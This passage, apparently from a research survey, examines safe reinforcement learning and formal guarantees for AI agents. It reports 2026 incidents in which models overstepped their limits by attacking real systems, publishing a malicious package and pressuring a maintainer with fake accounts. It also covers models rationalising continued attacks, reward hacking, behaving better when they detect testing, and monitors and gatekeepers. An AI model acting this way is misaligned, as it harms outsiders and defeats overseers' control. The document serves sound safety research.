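Leading AI companies have used parts of this approach, but the research on Safe RLHF and its successors includes no documented case of a leading company training a released model with a Lagrangian limit on harm. Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI and Anthropic reports that describe using prompts from deliberate attacks during RLHF. This practice resembles one part of Safe RLHF's training process but doesn't require a separate cost or a constraint.

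Several companies have also separated safety from helpfulness. The 2025 paper on HC-RLHF cites work from DeepMind in 2022 and OpenAI in 2024 that combined separate scores for the two. It describes Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, inconsistently, once as combining two scores heuristically and once as using the safety model as a constraint. Dai and colleagues say that Llama 2's approach required adjusting the weights on the two scores by hand, a step that Safe RLHF automates.

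Industry researchers have contributed to the newer methods, including InferenceGuard (Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab), RePO (SenseTime) and HC-RLHF (Sony AI). Their involvement shows commercial interest in the research, but not that the companies use the methods in their products.

The published experiments are also far smaller than commercial training. Most used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the largest, a check of LARA's calibration, used 8 billion. Companies rarely publish their full training methods, so some may use cost constraints without saying so.

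## Are the failures of today's AI agents safe reinforcement learning problems?

Some failures of today's AI agents are safe RL problems. An AI agent is now usually a language model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, reading files and sending messages. RL formalises this kind of decision-making, and safe RL tools have reduced unsafe behaviour where somebody could define the dangerous states in advance. Safe RL has much less to offer against failures like the most serious incidents of 2026, in which a model kept attacking real systems despite strong evidence that they were real.

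### The case for treating agent safety as RL

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that many failures of deployed agents are structural instances of known problems in reinforcement learning (RL). An agent receives observations and feedback on its progress, then chooses actions whose consequences may appear much later, which is how RL researchers have set up their problems for decades. The paper concludes that research on RL safety has principled tools for diagnosing and addressing these failures. It calls for deliberate collaboration that would give agent developers those tools and RL researchers real problems to work on.

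*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example that fits this argument. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the database, reads customers' emails, saves what it finds to a file and emails the team. Each step looks reasonable, but the email contains raw customer data, so the sequence is a data leak. A monitor that checked each step separately would probably approve them all. In RL terms, the cost of sending an email depends on the state, which includes everything the agent has already read.

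RL researchers also have names for what goes wrong when agents learn from feedback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes reward hacking in which the measured reward keeps rising while harmful side effects grow. It adds that updating an agent's prompts, memory or tools can remove safe behaviour the agent learned earlier without making it less competent.

The failures of today's AI agents can be formally described as safe RL problems, but that proves little by itself, because almost any activity that unfolds over time can be described as an RL problem. The description matters only if it leads to methods that prevent the failures.

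### Two sets of incidents

Both sets of incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, involving seven runs of four Claude models. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

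In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. It spent most of a session of almost 1,900 actions trying to get an account. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

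The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the other incident in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most severe run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), nobody was harmed.

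### Was it a wrong model of the world?

At first the Anthropic incidents looked like the familiar RL problem of an agent with a wrong model of its environment. In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise because the prompt said that everything was simulated. The engineers had the same wrong model, since they also thought the connection was closed.

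This explanation best fits an internal research model involved in one of the incidents. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. Even in this case, it may have stopped partly by luck, because it carried on attacking in most of the replays that Anthropic ran from earlier points in the session.

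Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was in scope because it had the same name as the fictional target. None of the prompts had said which systems were in scope. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The original task resembles a CMDP with a missing constraint, which the added clues supplied.

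Mythos 5 is harder to explain in this way, because it could recognise a real system but rarely did so while working on the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the session on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement that the evidence came from a real system.

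In one replay, Anthropic interrupted the model and asked how likely it was that the target was real. It answered 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Suppose that attacking a real company does 100 times as much harm as solving the exercise does good. At 5%, the expected harm is five times the benefit, so the agent should stop, but at 1% the two are equal. An agent that lowers its estimate whenever the estimate would require it to stop can justify almost any action. Berkenkamp and colleagues' safe-region method depends on margins of error that shrink only when new data arrive, and it would fail if they shrank whenever the agent needed smaller margins to proceed.

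Anthropic calls the problem "biased reasoning" combined with recklessness, and has withdrawn its earlier claim about what the model believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. They replayed it with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. Their edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack anyway.

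The two investigations changed what the model read in several ways:

| Added to the model's context | Investigators | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on the PyPI plan | Anthropic | Pursued the plan about 45% of the time, much as before |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Anthropic | Never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one |
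| A reminder of the task's scope, immediately before its next action | Anthropic | Stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Anthropic | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Sixteen edits about the maintainer | AISI | Continued in all 25 runs |
| The same edits and an instruction not to attack | AISI | Continued in 3 of 25 runs |

Explicit statements and prohibitions mostly worked, at least briefly, but facts from which the model should have inferred a prohibition did not. An instruction in the prompt can stop working within three turns, which supports one part of the safe RL approach, enforcing limits from outside the agent, as a shield does. Anthropic thinks its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But these results also mean that developers cannot rely on such an agent to infer limits they forgot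 to state.

### Exploration, goals and judgement

Mythos 5's search for an email account was exploration in the sense that Hubinger and Shah discussed, and of the kind that had worried Hubinger. The model was looking for ways to complete a task within a single episode. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it was no longer learning by trial and error in the usual sense. Most safe exploration methods limit the random actions that engineers add during training, so they would not have affected this search.

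The problem may still have begun in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. RL researchers would recognise this as a form of reward hacking, but the evidence for it is indirect. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its RL training runs, but such reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Adding more alignment-focused training environments reduced it. A better reward may therefore help, though a cost limit would help only if the cost covered bad reasoning.

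Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security exercises to see whether the AISI incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5's stated reasons for not doing so were mostly practical obstacles, so its score of zero may partly reflect a lack of skill.

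The newer Claude models did much better, but they also recognised far more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The worry resembles Leike and colleagues' absent supervisor test, in which an agent takes a forbidden shortcut only when nobody is watching. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

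Safe RL researchers would recognise the open connection and the missing scope as familiar problems. But continuing an attack after acknowledging that it would hurt a real person is a failure of goals or judgement. The workshop paper's thesis still holds in a weak form, since RL has a name for agents with the wrong objective, but alignment researchers did most of the work on that problem.

### Predicting violations before they happen

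Safe RL's methods carry over more directly when developers can say what is dangerous. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor, originally called Pro2Guard, that estimates how likely an agent is to stay safe. The monitor uses probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a system with random behaviour satisfies a formal rule.

The example is a household robot that may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen, and mark the unsafe combinations. The program then counts how often each combination followed another in past runs. The robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 17%. A small correction keeps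 possible but unobserved changes from getting a probability of zero.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, the monitor calculates

$$P_{safe}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,P_{safe}(s')$$

where unsafe states have a value of 0. Suppose the robot is outside the kitchen with the stove on. Each minute it has a 0.3 chance of returning, a 0.6 chance of staying away and a 0.1 chance of breaking the rule. If returning counts as safe, then P = 0.3 + 0.6P, so P is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the monitor would step in now, before the robot has broken any rule. A classical shield, by contrast, takes no account of probabilities.

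In driving simulations, the monitor warned of collisions and broken traffic laws up to 15.84 seconds ahead, at a threshold that caused no false alarms. With simulated household agents, prompting the agent again when risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The same trade-off between safety and task performance appeared in Safety Gym.

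Dhodapkar and Pishori applied a similar idea to office agents. They described the agent's state by the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states, which they grouped into five risk levels using 12 rules. They collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and fitted a separate Markov chain to each of four kinds of task.

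In 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of the 38 violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that evaluated each step separately caught only about half of the violations and raised many more false alarms.

These figures look less impressive when broken down by task. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs. A rule that flagged all communication and data-handling runs from the start, and no others, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor's scores are almost the same, so most of its success could come from identifying the kind of task. The monitor also classifies actions by the tool an agent uses and cannot detect whether private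 data has been removed from an email.

Monitors of this kind track only states and actions, so a model's reasoning cannot mislead them. That advantage matters for the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. But a monitor that tracks only states and actions would need a state that recorded whether a server was real, and in Anthropic's case the engineers were wrong about that.

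### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, asked whether an agent could work out the rules without anyone writing them. A language model plans its actions in a small grid world. After each attempt it sees its reward and, for every step, a single bit indicating whether the step was dangerous, but not why. The model's parameters stay fixed, but after every three attempts it reviews what happened and rewrites a short set of plain-English rules to guide the next three.

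Gallego writes the goal as a constrained problem, in which σ is the text of the rules and d is the danger signal:

$$\max_{\sigma}\ J_R(\pi_\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t\Big]=0$$

This is a CMDP with a cost limit of zero, except that the model searches over sentences instead of numerical parameters. The tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, so the two communities' work meets directly here. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median hidden scores after three rounds were:

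| Test | Fixed prompt | Reviewing the reward only | Reviewing rewards and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Off-switch | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky | −4 | 44 | 44 |

In the boat race, the model started with the safe strategy of going round the track the right way. When it reviewed only its reward, it learned to go the wrong way, and its visible reward fell as well. This supports Ray and colleagues' argument for keeping reward and cost separate. The model also learned rules that a designer might not think of, such as that certain cells are dangerous only when entered from the north. The approach also worked in five office-style text scenarios, including a database migration and a compliance review.

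The danger signal was unrealistically good, because Gallego derived it from the hidden score. When half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings, the average hidden score fell by only 15%, though it fell by 59% in the absent supervisor test. Every dangerous step in these trials produced a warning, but real monitors miss some dangers. In the 2026 incidents, the model received no warning that it was attacking a stranger.

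### Why safe behaviour may not carry over to new tasks

Agents get new tasks all the time, so developers need safe behaviour to generalise across them. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) argues that this is difficult partly because of the nature of safety, not only because training methods are poor.

If a drone is flying to a target ten metres ahead and the target moves one metre sideways, the direct heading changes by about 6 degrees. With a no-fly zone in between, the same move may make it better to pass the zone on the right instead of the left, so the best heading could jump by 60 degrees. A learner that has seen only a few targets will find it much easier to extend what it learned to new targets without the zone than with it.

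Slutzky and colleagues measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the solution for a given change in the task:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert}$$

Here Q describes the task and K(Q) is the best controller for it. The proof concerns a standard problem from control theory, in which a controller steers a simple linear system and the safe version must also withstand the worst disturbances within a set limit. Under certain technical conditions, the constant for the safe controller can be arbitrarily larger than the constant for the ordinary one.

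They then trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a neural network flying a simulated quadcopter and a Llama 3.2 language model doing customer-relations work. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to copy on new tasks.

The theorem covers only linear systems, and the experiments tested imitation, so neither shows that an external monitor would generalise badly. They do suggest that training on more examples of safe behaviour may not be enough. The incidents are consistent with this, since Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed real and simulated signals and had no intended solution within its scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would explain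 why Mythos 5 could answer such questions correctly but still act wrongly during a task.

### What resists transfer

Safe RL is difficult to apply to language-model agents because nobody can list every state and action for an agent that can run any program and contact anyone online. Dhodapkar and Pishori say it has to be adapted because it assumes continuous states and actions, which is not quite right, since the water-tank shield and the earliest CMDPs had finite lists of both. A designer who forbids particular actions has to foresee every way around the rules. For example, PyPI's registration checks and its blocks on email providers delayed Mythos 5 for more than a thousand actions but did not stop it.

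Researchers also have no agreed way to describe an agent's state. A pendulum's state is its angle and speed, but a language-model agent keeps track of its situation mainly through the text it has accumulated. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that small deviations in this text can compound even without an attacker. In the AISI incident, the model's summary of its work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, which Järviniemi and colleagues had to correct before they could run their experiments. A safe RL algorithm given the uncorrected summary as its state would have started from a false description of the world.

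Even a carefully chosen state may leave out too much. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, the current risk level alone predicted the next one 75% of the time, and adding the previous two levels raised this to 84%. A statistical test rejected the assumption, built into every MDP, that only the present state matters for what comes next. This made little difference to their monitor, since a version that also used the previous state caught the same share of violations.

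The most serious obstacle is the cost, the number a CMDP needs to record harm when it happens. The security exercises measured only whether the model found the flag. Nothing recorded the pressure on the maintainer, and a cost that counted actual damage would have been zero, because the attack failed. AISI noticed the incident when its security team saw unusual data leaving its systems. Anthropic found three of its incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August, and an algorithm cannot keep a cost below a limit if the cost is recorded seven months late.

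### What safe RL gains from agents

Safe RL's benchmarks don't include these obstacles. In Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, a program counts every collision correctly, and the robot has a short list of possible movements. The workshop paper predicts that agents will reveal "fundamental gaps" in RL benchmarks and theory, and the incidents support this prediction.

One gap concerns tasks that nobody can complete safely. Anthropic has built a test with no solution inside the permitted scope, so the right response is to give up. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In theory, a CMDP handles this case easily, because a policy that earns no reward can still be the best one that meets the constraints. But an agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth Anthropic incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside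 systems after it could not abort its task.

RL researchers can study these cases directly, since Anthropic has published the full Mythos 5 transcript. But unlike a simulated robot or car, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

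## Can formal safety guarantees be extended to advanced AI?

Formal guarantees now cover some of the software that AI systems write and run on, but nobody has produced one for how an advanced AI system will behave in the open world. The main proposals extend the idea of a shield. A separate component checks each action the AI is about to take against a model of the world and a safety rule, and blocks any that are too risky. In 2026, AI made such proofs much easier to produce. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can model the world well enough, or define harm precisely enough, for such proofs to prevent severe harm.

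### Guaranteed safe AI enlarges the shield

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's output will change its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it won't. Each part has a simpler counterpart in the water-tank shield of Alshiekh and colleagues:

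| Part | Water-tank shield | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A finite list of what the water level can do, without probabilities | One model or many weighted models, which include their own uncertainty |
| Safety specification | A few rules in temporal logic, such as never overflowing | Any formal requirement that a system can fully meet, including a limit on the probability of harm |
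| Verifier | A program that finds the states from which the controller can always keep the rules | A proof, or a reliable upper limit on the chance of breaking the specification |
| Response to a failed check | Block or replace the action | Reject the output, or hand control to a backup system |

The two designs also respond differently when the world departs from the model. The water-tank shield permits every action once this happens, because its proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues instead want a monitor to look for signs that the world model is wrong, and a trustworthy backup to take over if it finds any. A backup is needed because switching the AI off isn't always enough. A moving car, for example, still needs a driver.

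A specification in this sense differs from an ordinary reward because a system must be able to satisfy it completely. Once an agent has met its specification, it has no reason to do more, whereas an agent maximising a reward without an upper limit always has a reason to seek more reward.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

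"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of the world model, specification and verifier by how much safety each would provide. The verifier's scale runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary tests fall near the bottom, and strong guarantees need at least level 8, which requires a known limit on how much the verifier has left unchecked. World models range from a black-box simulator to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. The water-tank shield would rank high for its verifier and world model, but its specification covers only a few narrow rules. The goal is to keep the strong proof while making the world model and specification cover much more.

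The paper's 17 authors come from several fields. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Joar Skalse have worked on AI safety; Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Skalse has studied reward hacking mathematically. Sanjit Seshia, Alessandro Abate and Clark Barrett specialise in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Joseph Halpern has worked on formal definitions of harm, and Ding Zhao's group at Carnegie Mellon has developed safe RL methods. None of the people who developed shielding is an author. The paper's survey of related work has headings for formal verification, program synthesis and safety engineering, but not for safe RL.

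### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to build such systems. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027.

Under the original plan, researchers would use frontier AI to do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings, with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that could verify its outputs. One part of the programme would build languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A second would develop the machine learning, and a third would try the whole system in real applications. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists the machine-learning call, which offered £18 million to a single team.

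ARIA cancelled that call shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also changed its choice of applications, dropping a planned second round of projects on physical systems and making cybersecurity its main focus. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot while companies might still decide not to make high-risk models openly available, but it concluded that events had ruled out that possibility. Existing projects continued, including one whose team has interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical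 models of their work.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. Ammann set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools that let many AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. According to the plan, timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now also aims to make society more resilient. ARIA has since announced £22 million for eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. Their targets include code used on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents.

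ARIA changed direction because of the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, so the change is not evidence that the original idea was technically impossible. But it leaves the most ambitious claim largely untested, because securing software requires a much simpler world model than running a hospital or an electricity grid. ARIA now plans to move into areas like hospitals and grids only as its tools mature.

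### A Bayesian estimate of harm

A proof based on one world model offers little protection if that model is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers many models at once, called theories. Yoshua Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

The system gives each theory a starting weight, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards theories that predict the observations well. Before the agent acts, the system calculates the probability of harm under each plausible theory. It vetoes the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a threshold.

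Suppose a delivery robot wants to cross an old bridge, and its owner accepts a 10% risk:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The bridge is worn | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| The bridge is about to fail | 0.1 | 0.40 |

The weighted average risk is about 6%, so a system that used the average would let the robot cross. A cautious system would use the third theory's estimate of 40% and forbid the crossing, if that theory counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all the likelier ones, so the third theory counts if α is 0.1 or less.

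They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

$$P(H=1\mid x,\tau^*,D)\ \le\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{I}^{\alpha}}P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)\qquad\text{if }\ \alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*)$$

H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation and proposed action, and D is the data so far. I^α is the set of plausible theories, τ* is the true theory, and P(τ*) is its starting weight. The proof works because the true theory generated the data, so with probability at least 1 − δ, its weight never falls below δ times its starting value. That keeps the true theory in the plausible set, so the set's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

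This result allows the data to change as the agent learns and acts. If the observations are instead independent samples from a fixed source, the true theory eventually dominates, and a single cautious theory is enough. The theorem for this case does not establish how much data the system needs.

Bengio and colleagues compare their Bayesian veto with probabilistic shielding, developed by Nils Jansen and others, which also blocks actions based on their probability of harm. Probabilistic shielding requires the true model of the environment, whereas the Bayesian veto only requires that the true theory be among its candidate theories. Berkenkamp and colleagues' safe-region method also allows for an uncertain model, but only for systems that behave smoothly.

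The assumptions are still strong. Someone must assemble a list of theories that includes the true one and gives it some weight. The system must calculate the weights exactly, which is far beyond any computer for a realistic set of theories. Developers do not have to write down a safety constraint, but they do need a process that produces information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that process to future work.

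The theorem also sets no limit on excessive caution. In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain threshold caused a fatal explosion, imitating a business whose most profitable choices are the most dangerous. With 1,024 theories given equal starting weights, a 95% confidence guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to 0, the veto rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With middling values of α, the veto performed much like one based on the average risk, sometimes with more deaths and less reward.

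Even knowing the exact risk of each action does not guarantee that an agent will survive a long run. If the veto permits a 10% risk of death at every step, an agent that takes that risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying. A developer who wants the agent to operate safely for a month therefore has to set a very strict limit on the risk of each action, or limit the total risk.

Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts harm itself and another predicts only whether the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so an agent might expect no penalty for harm that it hides. A cautious veto keeps both theories in its plausible set. If the true theory treats tampering as harmful, the veto can block the first attempt. This is a promising answer to one form of reward hacking, but it again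 depends on ideal calculations. In practice, a neural network would estimate the risk, and the agent might learn to find the network's errors.

### Can anyone model the world or define harm?

The best-known critique of these proposals, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the worst dangers from AI involve people, biology and other parts of the physical world.

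Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check its landing software for internal faults, but the proof did not cover the physical landing or a broken transistor in the computer. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

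Biology is even harder. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which was near the limit of the technology. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person would also require detailed measurements of that person's body. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly objected that proposals to verify the safety of DNA demand "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

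A commenter on Dickson's post replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues made. One example in their paper is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens. A machine can compare an order with a list without simulating anyone's body. This is a good reply for known pathogens, but the paper also proposes an AI that could verify that any sequence has a low risk of harmful use. Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal, because a new pathogen would not be on the list.

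Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the general charge that the world is too complex to model. They say that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. The formula accounts for the model's errors, but a poor model of a long task produces a guarantee too weak to use. For this reason, they suggest verifying an AI's actions over short periods and stopping it, or moving it to a safe mode, if the next check fails. Nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, so they suggest that the model allow a whole range of possible human actions and that the verifier check every one. This resembles the water-tank shield's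 treatment of the water level and has the same drawback, since very few of the AI's actions are provably safe if people might do anything.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must itself predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because the AI's knowledge might be spread through a neural network in a form nobody can inspect. An AI can also do serious damage with a poor model of the world, as some did in the 2026 security incidents when they treated real companies as simulated ones.

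Proponents of formal guarantees also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can challenge an assumption only if someone has stated it, but the stated assumptions may still be false.

Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the term is vague, and that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on many facts about the recipient. If developers substitute a simpler measure, it can fail in the same way as a misspecified cost function. Dickson adds that misinformation may consist entirely of true statements and authentic photographs in a misleading context.

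A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* pointed out that the problem exists even for software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send a harmless-looking sequence of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Such a proof would need a description of every other system the program might affect. For the same reason, it is easier to verify that outsiders cannot break into an AI company's server than to verify that the company's agent will never harm an outsider.

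Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied in the same discussion that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, and do not have to verify existing ones. He wanted to protect software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI, and to let people use designs from an untrusted AI as long as it supplies a proof that a trusted program can check. Another participant welcomed this but called it a partial solution, since a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro agreed that a hidden AI could be a huge problem.

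*Provably Safe AI*, a talk by Tegmark, describes translating what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and verifying the code instead of the network. An automated system wrote such code for a small network that had learned to add numbers. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Addition has an obvious specification, and nobody has shown that the method works for something like giving medical advice. Tegmark nevertheless wants governments to ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs whose risks nobody has measured.

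A proof about a physical machine also has to describe that particular machine. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of checking. Ammann also treats this as an open problem, and her plan includes research on how people who did not produce a proof can know which system it covers.

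On the whole, Dickson is right about broad guarantees for AI in the physical and social world, and the defenders are right that many useful guarantees are much narrower. They disagree less about mathematics than about how much of the danger from AI those narrower guarantees would remove.

### AI has made proofs much cheaper

Until recently, even narrow guarantees required too much labor for most software. Verifying seL4, a small but critical operating-system component, took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change this. A model may write invalid proofs, but a proof checker, a small and trusted program, rejects them and makes the model try again, so people need to trust the checker rather than the AI.

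In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, and they were right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), or about 1.5 million per library. No person could read them all, so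 confidence in them depends on the proof checker.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Such tests can find a crash but cannot rule one out. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of these test programs finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

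This is a major advance in the verifier, but the researchers could keep the specification and the world model simple. "The program does not crash" is a useful specification for almost any library, so nobody had to work out what each one was for. A library that unpacked every file incorrectly but never crashed would pass. The world model described one type of processor and the Linux operating system, which are complicated but follow written rules, whereas no comparable rules exist for a customer, a virus or an electricity market.

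A proof can also miss faults in whatever the program runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in the language Lean. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

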